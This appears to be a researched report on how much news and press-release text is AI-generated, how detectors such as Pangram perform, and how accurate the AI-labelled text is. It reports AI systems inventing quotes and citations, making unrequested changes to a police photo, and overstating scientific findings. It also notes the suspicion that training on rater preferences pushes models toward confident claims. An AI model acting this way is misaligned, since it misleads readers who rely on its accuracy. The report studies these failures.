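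The *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly labels as AI. Researchers can measure it on writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, almost none of which can be AI text. Russell and colleagues used such opinion articles, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (October 2026) used abstracts of scientific papers, and the digital marketing agency Graphite used web articles. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a free version of Pangram on webpages for the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram on about 2,000 human-written passages in six genres, including news.

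| Who tested Pangram | Human writing used | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The company | News | 0.001% |
| Jabarian and Imas | News passages | 0.08% |
| Russell and colleagues | 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022 | 0.10% |
| The study of scientific abstracts | 5,000 abstracts | 0.02% |
| Graphite | 15,700 web articles dated before ChatGPT | 1.84% |
| Bestvater and colleagues (free version) | About 88,000 .com pages captured in 2021 and 2022 | About 1.1% |

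The false alarm rate is very low for edited prose and 10 to 20 times higher for the open web, which includes product pages and formulaic marketing copy. Graphite's rate may be high partly because it collected its articles in 2026, and some may have old dates but newer text. This cannot explain the rate for the Pew pages, which an archive saved before ChatGPT existed. The rate for local newspapers is probably between those for a national opinion page and the web at large. At a rate of 0.1 percent, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged articles would be false alarms. At Graphite's 1.84 percent, there would be about 3,100, and removing them would lower the flagged share from 9.1 to about 7.5 percent, which is still substantial.

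Pangram's "mixed" label is less trustworthy than its "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram's false positive rate on student essays was very low when only the "AI" label counted as AI, and much higher when "mixed" did too.

Detectors also miss AI text, and how much depends on how people used the model. When Jabarian and Imas had models write passages similar to human ones, Pangram missed at most 0.33 percent of the AI-written news passages, according to Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?*. Newsrooms often have a model rewrite human-written text, which is harder to detect. In the study of scientific abstracts, Pangram labelled between 26 percent (social sciences) and 45 percent (health sciences) of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, with large differences between model versions. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined 105 articles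 from websites known for publishing AI text. If all of them were AI-written, which the researchers assumed but could not confirm, Pangram missed 31 percent and its rival GPTZero about 30 percent.

Russell and colleagues compared the same two detectors on 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. The detectors agreed on 88 percent. GPTZero labelled 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated as human, but only 10 of the other 500 as AI. Russell and colleagues attribute this to how each detector treats mixed text. But their test already counted GPTZero's mixed verdicts as AI, so GPTZero had labelled those 108 articles human, not mixed.

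Human-labelled articles are far more common in real newspapers than in that balanced sample, so these results have to be weighted. GPTZero would miss about a fifth of the AI-generated group, but it would flag 2 percent of the much larger human group as AI-generated. In total it would flag roughly 6 percent of articles, close to Pangram's 5.2 percent, even though the two tools would disagree about many individual articles. The overall share is therefore more reliable than the individual labels, which the accuracy check depends on.

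Pangram's maker also has a stake in the result, because a finding that newspapers contain a lot of undisclosed AI text helps it sell its detector. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, and two of them founded it, according to Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that Pangram raised $9 million in July 2026 and has a deal to let readers scan posts on Substack, the newsletter platform. However, Jabarian and Imas, who do not work for Pangram, found it the only tool they tested that kept false positives below 0.5 percent without losing accuracy, and Russell's team has published its article links and code so that others can repeat the count.

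Perhaps the best evidence that the detector's labels reflect AI use comes from ten reporters who had several flagged articles in 2025. The team collected 20,132 articles from their careers. The flagged share was about zero before ChatGPT, then 16 percent in 2023, 36 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025. If the detector were only reacting to a reporter's natural style, it would have flagged the older articles as well. The reporters are not typical, since the team picked them for heavy use. None replied to the team's emails.

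Their flagged articles were also vaguer. In a 2019 story about California's Salton Sea, one reporter named the official who had briefed a meeting and gave the date. A later flagged article on the same subject described a new state agency as "poised to lead the charge". Vague writing like this can leave readers with less information even if no sentence is false.

### Opinion pages and disclosure

Big national papers print little AI text in their news pages and more in their opinion pages. Russell and colleagues collected 44,803 opinion articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Between June and September 2025, an AI detector flagged 4.6 percent of opinion pieces and 0.7 percent of the same papers' news articles. The rate for opinion pieces was ten times the rate for news at the Post and less than twice the rate for news at the Times. Most of the flagged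 opinion pieces mixed human and AI writing, and most were by occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. The rate for regular columnists was below 0.5 percent.

In August 2026 the news site Semafor repeated the exercise. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, ran 310 recent guest columns from the three papers through Pangram, which labelled 10 as AI and another 40 as partly AI, or 16 percent in total. Because the sample included only guest columns, this figure does not show that the overall share has more than tripled since 2025.

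Two of the contributors described how they had used AI. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller said that he writes everything with AI, which matches the detector's score of 100 percent for his column in the Journal. Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, also scored 100 percent for a column in the Post. He said the thinking was his own and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him. If his account is accurate, a column can score 100 percent after what its writer considers light editing, and readers cannot tell from the score who supplied the facts.

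Few newspapers tell readers when they publish AI text. Russell and colleagues read 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed it. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under conditions and two banned it. In an earlier sample of 100, the few disclosures appeared only in weather forecasts and air-quality alerts, according to Pangram. Some nondisclosure may be legitimate, because a newspaper may reasonably decide that a grammar check needs no notice, and a wrongly flagged article needs no disclosure.

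### Counts from elsewhere

Other studies also found that AI text has spread, but their percentages measure different things. *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024, including opinion pieces from major, local and college papers in several English-speaking countries. It counted an article as AI-written only if at least two of three detectors, none of them Pangram, flagged it. After ChatGPT's release, the share of opinion pieces that were AI-written rose to about ten times its earlier level at local outlets and nearly nine times at college papers, and it changed least at major papers.

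The pattern by size matches the American newspaper study, which used a different set of detectors. Multiples such as "tenfold" mean less than they seem to, because the baseline is detector error. Nearly all the articles flagged before ChatGPT must be false positives or older automated templates. Some flagged radio and broadcast items were templates for weather forecasts and subscription advertisements.

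In *From Perceptions to Evidence*, Ozdemir (2026) trained a Turkish language model on 1,800 newspaper articles from 2021 and on ChatGPT's rewrites of them, then applied it to more than 3,500 articles published by three Turkish newspapers between 2023 and 2026. The model flagged about 2.5 percent of them as AI-written. But it was wrong about 2 percent of the time on test articles whose origin was known, so the true share could be close to zero. The flagged share also did not rise over the four years, which is consistent with a steady rate of false alarms. However, the AI-written training text came from only one chatbot, so the model may have missed text from others.

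Ozdemir's paper also describes an error that could be spotted without an AI detector. In January 2026 a Turkish newspaper printed a line-up for Fenerbahçe's football match against Aston Villa that included players who had already left the club. When Ozdemir asked ChatGPT for a Fenerbahçe line-up, it gave almost the same names. This suggests the newspaper may have used AI, though a careless reporter with an old team sheet could have made the same mistake.

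Estimates for the web as a whole are much higher. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reported that Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language articles and found that about half of new ones were mainly AI-generated, a share that has held steady since early 2025. The sample includes blog posts and lists of product recommendations, so that share is not an estimate for journalism.

Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10 percent of English webpages in July 2026 as AI-written, and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, corrected for detector errors and estimated that 24 percent of all webpages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. They also found that AI text was least common on the best-connected sites (12 percent) and most common on obscure ones (28 percent). A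 newspaper with few staff and few links from other sites is more like the obscure sites.

### How many errors the articles contained

To check accuracy, Russell and colleagues read 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one false claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles (95 percent confidence interval 32 to 51 percent) and five of the human-labelled ones (2 to 11 percent). The observed rate was 8.2 times as high for the AI-labelled articles, and the data are compatible with a ratio anywhere from about 3 to 20, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

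The paper gives four examples:

| Newspaper | What the article stated | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| LA Sentinel | 52 percent of adult women in the US are on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme | 19 percent |
| Santa Fe Reporter | A federal programme will expire in June 2030 | It will expire in 2027 |
| Suncoast News | Quotations from a Board of Commissioners meeting | Most are not in the transcript, though many resemble what people said |
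| The Advocate-Messenger | The paper appears in print five days a week | It appears twice a week |

The Suncoast News, like Ars Technica and The New York Times, printed paraphrases in quotation marks. The Advocate-Messenger's mistake was in an article about its own history, so anyone who worked there could have caught it. The LA Sentinel piece also called Donald Trump the former president in 2025. That error could have come from a model whose training text ended before he returned to office, or from someone copying an old article.

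The Medicaid figure is harder to classify because it comes in a sentence beginning "We know that", which could be a speaker's own words. If so, the speaker made the mistake and the article reported it accurately, though a reporter should still have checked it. Russell and colleagues call every factual inaccuracy they found a hallucination, including those in the human-labelled articles, so their count does not separate model inventions from ordinary errors.

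### Reasons the gap could be misleading

AI-generated articles come disproportionately from certain small papers and chains, which may have fewer editors to catch mistakes, and they cover different subjects from the human-written articles. If human-written articles in those papers contain more errors than average, part of the gap is due to the papers rather than to AI. But to explain the whole gap, human writers at those papers would have to make about eight times as many errors as human writers elsewhere, which seems unlikely. A stronger design would compare articles from the same paper on the same subject. The ten reporters would have suited this well, since the team had their work from before and after they started using AI, but it compared the style of that work and did not check its accuracy.

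The fact-checkers' expectations may matter more. Russell and colleagues do not report whether the fact-checkers knew each article's label, or whether a second person repeated the check. Someone who knows that a detector has labelled an article AI-generated may look harder for mistakes. If this doubled the number of errors found in the AI group, the true rate would be about 20 percent, still four times the human rate.

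The result could also be skewed if human-written articles contain more claims that outside readers cannot check, because more of their errors would have gone unnoticed. Much local reporting, for example, consists of what people told the reporter by phone. All four published examples involve something anyone can look up: a national statistic, the expiry of a law, a public transcript and a printing schedule.

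This would help explain why the error rate for human-labelled articles is only 5 percent, when Maier's sources found factual errors in 48 percent of stories. His sources knew their own ages, their job titles and what they had said, and they also marked misspellings and wrong headlines. The 5 percent is best read as the share of articles with an error that a stranger could find. Nobody knows what error rate Maier's method would give for AI-labelled articles. Their rate might rise as steeply as the human one, or less steeply because so many of their errors are already visible to a stranger.

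The detector's mistakes probably have the opposite effect, narrowing the gap in errors between the two groups. Human-written articles mislabeled as AI would tend to lower the AI group's error count, and AI articles mislabeled as human would tend to raise the human group's.

However, the articles that the detector misses are unlikely to be a random sample. When an editor thoroughly rewrites an AI draft, the software has less to recognise and the editor has more chances to notice a wrong date. The 41 percent therefore applies to text that still reads like a model's output when published. It is weak evidence about drafts that somebody reworked and checked, or about articles in which a reporter used AI only to shorten a paragraph. The check did not cover mixed articles, where such uses are more likely to show up.

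CNET's audit did not need an AI detector because the company knew which articles its AI engine had drafted. The audit led to corrections in more than half of them, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). Thus, two methods with different weaknesses both found faults in a large share of AI-drafted articles.

### What the rates would mean for newspapers as a whole

Since most articles are still human-written, a high error rate in AI text has a limited effect on the total. If the rates from the 200 articles held for all 186,507, the sum would look like this:

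| Label | Share of all articles | Articles with an error | Erroneous articles as a share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 5.2% | 41% | 2.1% |
| Human-written | 90.9% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Mixed | 3.9% | Not checked | Unknown |

Excluding the mixed articles, about 7 percent of articles would contain an error, compared with 5 percent if people had written them all and made errors at the human rate. AI-generated ones would make up about one in 18 of these articles but nearly a third of those with errors.

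The overall error rate could be well above or below 7 percent because the sampling error on the rate for human-written articles is large. The increase from AI-generated articles is less uncertain. They would add between 1.4 and 2.5 percentage points, allowing for sampling error in both groups. If mixed articles contain errors as often as AI-generated ones, the overall rate would be about 8 percent, and if they match human-written ones, it would stay at about 7 percent.

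The national average greatly understates the problem for someone who relies for local news on a paper with many AI-written articles. At papers with a circulation above 100,000, where the detector flagged 1.7 percent of articles, AI could add at most about 0.6 percentage points to the error rate, even if every flagged article were as unreliable as the AI-generated ones. At a chain where it flagged 15 percent, the same calculation gives more than 5 points, which would double the error rate.

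The estimate also assumes that people would have written the same articles without AI. Some of those articles would probably not exist, since a paper with two reporters may use AI to cover council meetings it used to skip. Without AI, its readers would see fewer errors but also less news. The estimate also covers only the summer of 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the share of AI text may have grown, so the number of errors could have risen or fallen. Nobody has repeated the accuracy check on newer articles.

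### Complaints and corrections over time

Complaints to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which regulates most of Britain's newspapers and magazines, rose by a third, from 4,879 in 2024 to 6,534 in 2025. One might expect such a rise if AI had damaged accuracy across the press.

That increase cannot be attributed to newspapers' use of AI. The totals count all complaints received, whether or not IPSO found anything wrong, and they cover privacy, harassment and discrimination as well as accuracy. They also do not separate out complaints about AI-assisted articles. A single article can account for most of a year's complaints. A Jeremy Clarkson column in The Sun in December 2022 drew more than 25,000, several times the total for 2025. Chatbots may also have made complaints easier to write, which would raise the number even if the newspapers had not changed.

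Corrections have a similar weakness. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) used newspapers' correction notices to classify human errors, on the assumption that people had written the articles. That assumption is safe for older newspapers but becomes less safe each year. Comparing corrections from before and after the adoption of AI would require notices that reliably identify the cause of each error, and most do not. Politiken's correction of its fact box, for example, led readers to blame the wrong tool.

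Maier's survey would avoid these difficulties because it does not depend on anyone complaining. A researcher could send his questionnaire to sources in AI-flagged and human-labelled stories from the same papers, without telling them which was which, and compare the answers with two decades of earlier results. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

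## Press releases: how many are AI-written and what goes wrong in them

Nobody appears to have checked a sample of AI-written press releases for factual errors, as Russell and colleagues did with newspaper articles. The best research on releases measures how much AI text they contain. The evidence on accuracy consists of one year-long trial at a scientific journal's press office and a handful of cases, few of which involve a conventional press release.

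### Estimating AI use in a whole collection

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 537,413 corporate press releases distributed through PR Newswire, PRWeb and Newswire from January 2022 to September 2024. They also analysed 15,919 releases from 97 United Nations country teams.

Russell and colleagues ran a detector on each article and counted the labels. Liang and colleagues treated each collection as a mixture instead of labelling individual documents. In this mixture, AI wrote or substantially changed a share of the sentences, called α (alpha), and people wrote the rest, 1 − α. If P is how often a word appears in human sentences and Q is how often it appears in AI sentences, its expected frequency in the mixture is (1 − α)P + αQ. Researchers who know P and Q can estimate α from the observed frequency.

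Here is an example with invented numbers, counted per 10,000 sentences:

| Word | Human sentences (P) | AI sentences (Q) | New releases | α that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pivotal" | 10 | 110 | 30 | 20% |
| "but" | 200 | 100 | 182 | 18% |

No single α fits both words exactly. The real method uses many words and picks the α that makes the whole set of observed sentences most probable, so an oddity in one word has little effect on the estimate. Many people write "pivotal" without AI help, so the method cannot classify a single release, but a sudden tripling of the word's frequency across a collection suggests AI use.

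The human frequencies came from releases published in 2021, or 2019 for the UN. To get the AI frequencies, the team had GPT-3.5 reduce human texts to outlines and then expand the outlines into full prose, to imitate a writer who gives a chatbot some notes. They then tested the method on mixtures they had made with between 0 and 25 percent AI text. Every estimate was too high, by 2 to 3.3 percentage points. The last column of the next table corrects for this, using the true share that produced the same estimate in the tests.

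| Source | Estimate with no AI text | Late 2023 | September 2024 | Latest figure, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 2.3% | 24.3% | 23.8% | about 21% |
| PR Newswire | 2.9% | 16.4% | 16.5% | about 13% |
| PRWeb | 2.1% | about 15% | No data after January 2024 | about 12% |
| UN country teams | 2.5% | 10.1% | 13.7% | about 11% |

The share of AI text in press releases began to rise three or four months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On the newswires it rose steeply through 2023 and then levelled off, while in UN press releases it kept rising slowly. Science and technology releases had the highest share at the end of 2023, at 16.8 percent on both PR Newswire and PRWeb.

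### What the 24 percent figure means

Publicity for the study exaggerated its best-known result, an estimate that AI wrote about 24 percent of the sentences in Newswire's corporate press releases. Cell Press, which publishes the journal in which the study appeared, announced that AI "wrote nearly a quarter of corporate press releases in 2024", and Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI* reproduces the announcement. Because α is a share of sentences, the figure could mean that AI wrote a quarter of the releases from start to finish, or that it wrote a quarter of every release. The figure also comes from Newswire alone, which had the highest estimate of the wires and so few releases after ChatGPT that the team left it out of its detailed checks.

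The estimates may also be too low. The method cannot reliably recognise AI text that a person has heavily edited, or text from a model that imitates human writing well, so Liang and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound. The correction in the table does not account for this, because the test mixtures contained no heavily edited AI text. The share of releases in which AI played some part could be much higher than 24 percent.

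More importantly, the method does not measure accuracy, so it cannot distinguish an invented market forecast from a correct one. It also cannot show whether a press officer used AI to produce a first draft, smooth a paragraph or translate a text from Spanish. UN teams in Latin America and the Caribbean had the highest estimates, at about 21 percent, compared with 11 to 14 percent in most other regions. Translation is one possible reason.

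A different method gave a similar result for the UN. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran the AI detector GPTZero on 8,326 releases from 60 country teams. It flagged less than 1 percent in every year before 2022, then 1.6 percent in 2022, 12.5 percent in 2023 and as many as 20 percent in 2024. These are percentages of releases, so the 2024 figure is unsurprisingly higher than the 13.7 percent estimated for sentences. The three researchers, too, suspected that translation into English explained part of the rise.

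### Use since 2024

Liang and colleagues suggest that the plateau may have occurred because everyone who wanted to use AI was already using it, or because newer models' writing is harder for the method to recognise. They checked the second explanation partly by rebuilding the AI sample with newer GPT-4 models, which raised the estimates only slightly.

Whichever is right, the plateau may not have lasted. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of all web pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. Press releases may have followed a different trend, and there seems to be no comparable count of them after September 2024. The newer evidence on releases comes from surveys, all by companies that sell services to press offices.

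| Who ran and published the survey | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Muck Rack, which sells public relations software | 564 professionals, December 2025 | 76% use generative AI |
| PR Newswire, a distribution wire | Nearly 1,000 communications staff, published October 2025 | More than half of companies use it for parts of their releases |
| Meltwater, which sells media monitoring, with the agency We. Communications | More than 1,100 professionals, published January 2026 | Over 90% of teams use it, but only 13% call it highly integrated |

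The differences are partly due to what each company counted, since a team counts as using AI even if only one member does. PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025) gives that figure in its headline, but its list of findings reports 57 percent only for a separate question, about whether releases had made brands more visible. The two results may both be 57 percent, but "more than half" is a safer description of AI use. Meltwater (2026) lists drafting press releases among several uses but gives no separate percentage for it.

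The survey by Muck Rack (2026) is the most useful because it separates AI use by task. Among users, 86 percent edit with AI and 74 percent write with it. Editing leaves fewer traces than writing, and press officers don't use AI for everything, which helps explain why three-quarters of them can be using AI when the word count detects it in less than a quarter of sentences. Muck Rack surveyed people mainly by email, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

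In 2024, 61 percent of AI users told Muck Rack that they revised most of the AI's output. Muck Rack (2025) reported that this had fallen by 10 percent a year later. Better models may explain the fall, as Muck Rack suggested, but so could *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. Even a press officer who revises an AI draft may change its tone and leave a wrong percentage untouched.

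### The trial at Science

The press team at *Science* sends reporters summaries of forthcoming research papers, usually about five a week, each 250 to 350 words long. Reporters rely on these to choose and write stories, so an error could reach many outlets at once. In December 2023 the team decided to test whether ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, could write them. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the trial, described it in the Grammar Girl podcast episode *What a ‘Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI* and in an interview with The Last Word on Nothing, *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases* (2025).

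Each week for about a year, the writers chose up to two papers they had already summarised, about 64 in all. They favoured papers that would be hard to handle, with a lot of jargon, human subjects or a controversial topic. For each paper, ChatGPT was asked for a general summary in lay language, a precise summary that a high school student could follow, and a summary that followed the team's own template. The writer of the published summary then scored ChatGPT's versions from 1 to 5 on how compelling they were and whether they could go into the press package. The averages were all between 2 and 3.

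ChatGPT restated papers competently but rarely explained how a result fitted into its field. It called so many findings "groundbreaking" that the team eventually changed its instructions to forbid the word, the only change they made. When asked to cover two related studies in one summary, it covered only one. Another summary was so far off that the writer asked whether ChatGPT had received the right paper. It did better on review articles, which Eisenstadt attributes to a human author having already interpreted the research.

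ChatGPT's most serious error was presenting a correlation as a cause, which it did a few times. A paper in *Science Advances* had found that a higher body mass index in childhood was associated with a higher risk of schizophrenia, a link that disappeared in adulthood. ChatGPT proposed the title "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". Eisenstadt pointed out that an editor who had not read the paper might well miss this error, and that finding it would mean reading the study through to its methods. An editor who has to do that saves no time by using the AI draft.

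Eisenstadt (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?*, concluded that ChatGPT did not meet the team's standards. The design probably put ChatGPT at a disadvantage, since the judges knew which summary it had written, had written the competing one themselves, and had reason to worry about their jobs. Eisenstadt defends using these judges by arguing that someone who already knows a study will notice when a summary fails to mention that it was done in mice. She also said the team had no time for the extra work of blind judging. The scores measure whether a summary was fit to use, so they cannot be converted into an error rate.

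The trial also ended before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were in wide use. Its instructions were basic and included no example of a good summary. A current model with better instructions would very likely score higher, but it is less clear whether it would still overstate findings. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes an intermediate test in which six of ten models systematically overstated results. Press officers also exaggerated health research well before they had chatbots, so the fair comparison is with ordinary releases, few of which come from teams as careful as the one at *Science*.

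### Confirmed and suspected cases

It is hard to find a conventional press release with a quote, figure or study that AI demonstrably invented. The confirmed cases involve other kinds of publicity. In February 2024 the campaign of Philadelphia's sheriff, Rochelle Bilal, admitted that ChatGPT had generated more than 30 favourable news stories on its website. The site credited the stories to real local outlets and gave each a publication date. According to Fortune (2024), it attributed four to The Philadelphia Inquirer, whose archives contain none of them.

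The one confirmed police case involves a photograph. The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 an officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge to a picture of seized drugs. ChatGPT added the badge but also altered the packaging and other details, and the department posted the picture on Facebook without noticing. Commenters spotted the garbled lettering. The department first denied that AI had generated the picture, then confirmed it, according to the AI Incident Database, and published the original alongside the altered version. As with the *Guardian* sentences in Preston's book review, the AI tool made changes the user hadn't asked for.

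The trailer for Francis Ford Coppola's film *Megalopolis* used fabricated quotes in which critics panned his earlier work, to make the point that critics had been wrong about him before. The Decoder's *Marketing consultant loses job because he doesn't understand generative AI* relays a report in the trade publication Deadline, based on sources, that the consultant responsible had got the quotes from an AI tool. Three sources told 404 Media that the crime-alert app Citizen was sending out AI-written alerts that no person had read first. In one, according to 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review*, "motor vehicle accident" had become "murder vehicle accident".

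In other cases, AI use is only suspected. In November 2026 the company behind GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to the consultancy Accenture. *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (Tech Times UK, 2026) attributes all 31 to one report in its headline, but the article explains that two of the papers were not official Accenture publications. Accenture blamed human error for the mistakes in the third, a report on agriculture, and said it had found no evidence that AI caused them. Language models often produce false citations, so suspicion is reasonable, but people also make mistakes in references. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents. Press releases are often based on such documents, so a false study in a report can end up in a release written entirely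 by a person.

### Why confirmed cases are so few

Press releases may contain few AI errors, because press officers usually write about their own organisation, whose products and staff they know, and several people approve the text. But there are also reasons why errors would stay hidden.

One explanation for why few AI errors in press releases have come to light is that nobody is looking for them. Tobitt keeps a list of journalism's AI mistakes, but there is no obvious counterpart for press releases. Another is that releases mostly quote the organisation's own people, and a chief executive who has approved an invented quote has no reason to complain about it. In the documented newspaper cases, the person who complained was often the one misquoted. The publicity errors that did come to light involved things outsiders could check, such as a newspaper's archive, a critic's old review or a photograph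 with gibberish in it.

Organisations can also change a release on their own website without telling anyone. Corrections on newswires are easier to trace. When Markup AI, a company that sells software for checking the quality of corporate text, had to correct a release in June 2026, PR Newswire reissued it under a heading marked as a correction (Markup AI, 2026). Reporters can see from such a heading that the text has changed, but not whether AI or something else caused the error. If a reporter phones to query a figure, the press office can supply the right one without the mistake becoming public.

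In a Muck Rack survey covered by Axios' *PR professionals have tripled AI use since 2023* (2025), only 20 percent of PR professionals at agencies said they disclosed all their AI use. Without disclosure, an outsider who finds a wrong figure in a release cannot tell whether a model or an employee put it there.

### Rules for AI text in releases

Distribution wires mostly deliver what clients write, and news agencies that carry the releases also distance themselves from the content. The Australian agency AAP tells readers that the releases on its site are third-party content it had no part in creating. PR Newswire has a commercial interest both in promoting press releases as a reliable source when AI makes online text harder to trust and in selling its own AI-powered distribution platform. Its president says language models cite press releases heavily, so a false figure in a release could also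 appear in chatbots' answers.

That leaves the rules to the organisations that issue the releases. In Muck Rack's December 2025 survey, 51 percent of respondents worked somewhere with a policy on AI use, up from 21 percent in 2024, and 43 percent had received training. The precautions the survey reports mainly limit what staff enter into the model, which protects confidential information but does not make the output more accurate. For example, 77 percent avoid entering financial data and 69 percent avoid entering personal or proprietary material.

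After the drug photograph, the Westbrook police decided to stop using AI for social media posts, according to the Sun Journal. The *Science* team also decided against using AI for its summaries. Eisenstadt said the team would need very rigorous fact-checking if it ever changed its mind, because it takes a long time to win back a reporter who has been misled once.

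## Controlled tests: what models get wrong and what checkers catch

An audit of published articles counts only the errors that remain after checking. If a newspaper has many, an audit can't establish whether its drafts were bad or its checking was poor. Researchers can study the two stages separately in controlled tests. In some, they give a model a known source and compare its output with it. In others, they insert errors into AI text and see whether people notice.

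### Summaries that claim more than the study

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) report an unusually large test in which six of ten models systematically overstated scientific results. They collected 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 600 of full medical articles. Four of the models were in wide use when the study began in January 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2 and LLaMA 2), and the other six were leading models in March 2025.

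Two researchers then coded every text for broad conclusions. A conclusion counted as broad if it described whole categories of people without a number or named sample, stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it had a broad conclusion and the original had none. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from a model, coded 100 of them and largely agreed with the other two.

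One abstract concluded that weekly injections of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and that the drug did not affect body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 turned this into a statement that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in these patients. A health reporter could print that sentence without suspecting that it omits the doses, the 26-week period and the placebo comparison, or that "safe" was not in the original conclusion.

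The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts had one themselves, so a perfectly faithful model would score about 20.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
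| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Newer models were mostly worse than older ones from the same company, although ChatGPT-4.5 did better than the two GPT models before it. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training made the newer models worse, because people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, and a model trained on those ratings would learn to drop qualifications. The opposite error, narrowing a broad claim, was rare and affected between 0 and 7 percent of summaries from the six recent models.

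The last column shows the study's oddest result. Across the models, an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely, with an odds ratio of 1.90 (95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the instruction nearly doubled them. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. The interval is wide, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved under the instruction, and the study tested only one wording. More specific instructions may still help. When Zhang and colleagues required exact copying from medical guidelines, GPT-5.4 nearly always complied. An instruction to keep the past tense, the sample and the numbers would also be specific. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend telling models to keep the past tense, though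 they have not tried it.

The comparison with people used 100 medical articles already summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, a digest written by medical experts for other experts. The human summaries were no more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were more likely to contain them, with an odds ratio of 4.85 against the human summaries. This does not mean that broad conclusions were nearly five times as frequent. LLaMA 3.3's odds ratio against the original abstracts was 39, for example, but its reported share of broad conclusions was about four and a half times theirs. Journal Watch is also a demanding benchmark. University press offices have more reason to promote findings, so their summaries might compare less well with a chatbot's.

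The coding also calls for some caution, because it counts changes in grammar as well as in meaning. One published example is a summary with bariatric surgery "is associated" with a lower incidence of cancer, instead of the abstract's "was associated". Few readers would understand the evidence differently. By the same standard, most newspaper headlines about research overgeneralise. The rates therefore measure how often a model loosens a claim, and only some of those changes would deserve a correction.

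### Whether newer models still exaggerate

No one seems to have repeated this test on the models of 2026, so there is no direct evidence on whether the fault has shrunk. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It studied how people and models interpret broad statements, using 18 research conclusions shown to 432 people (192 laypeople and 240 with graduate or professional degrees) and to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion came in a flat version ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), a past-tense version and a hedged version. The people and the models rated on five-point scales how widely the conclusion applied and how credible it was.

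Laypeople rated the flat statements as applying more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, by about a third to half a point. ChatGPT-5's ratings were a quarter of a point higher than the laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were half a point higher. ChatGPT-5 also rated the flat statements about one point more credible than laypeople did, a large difference on a five-point scale.

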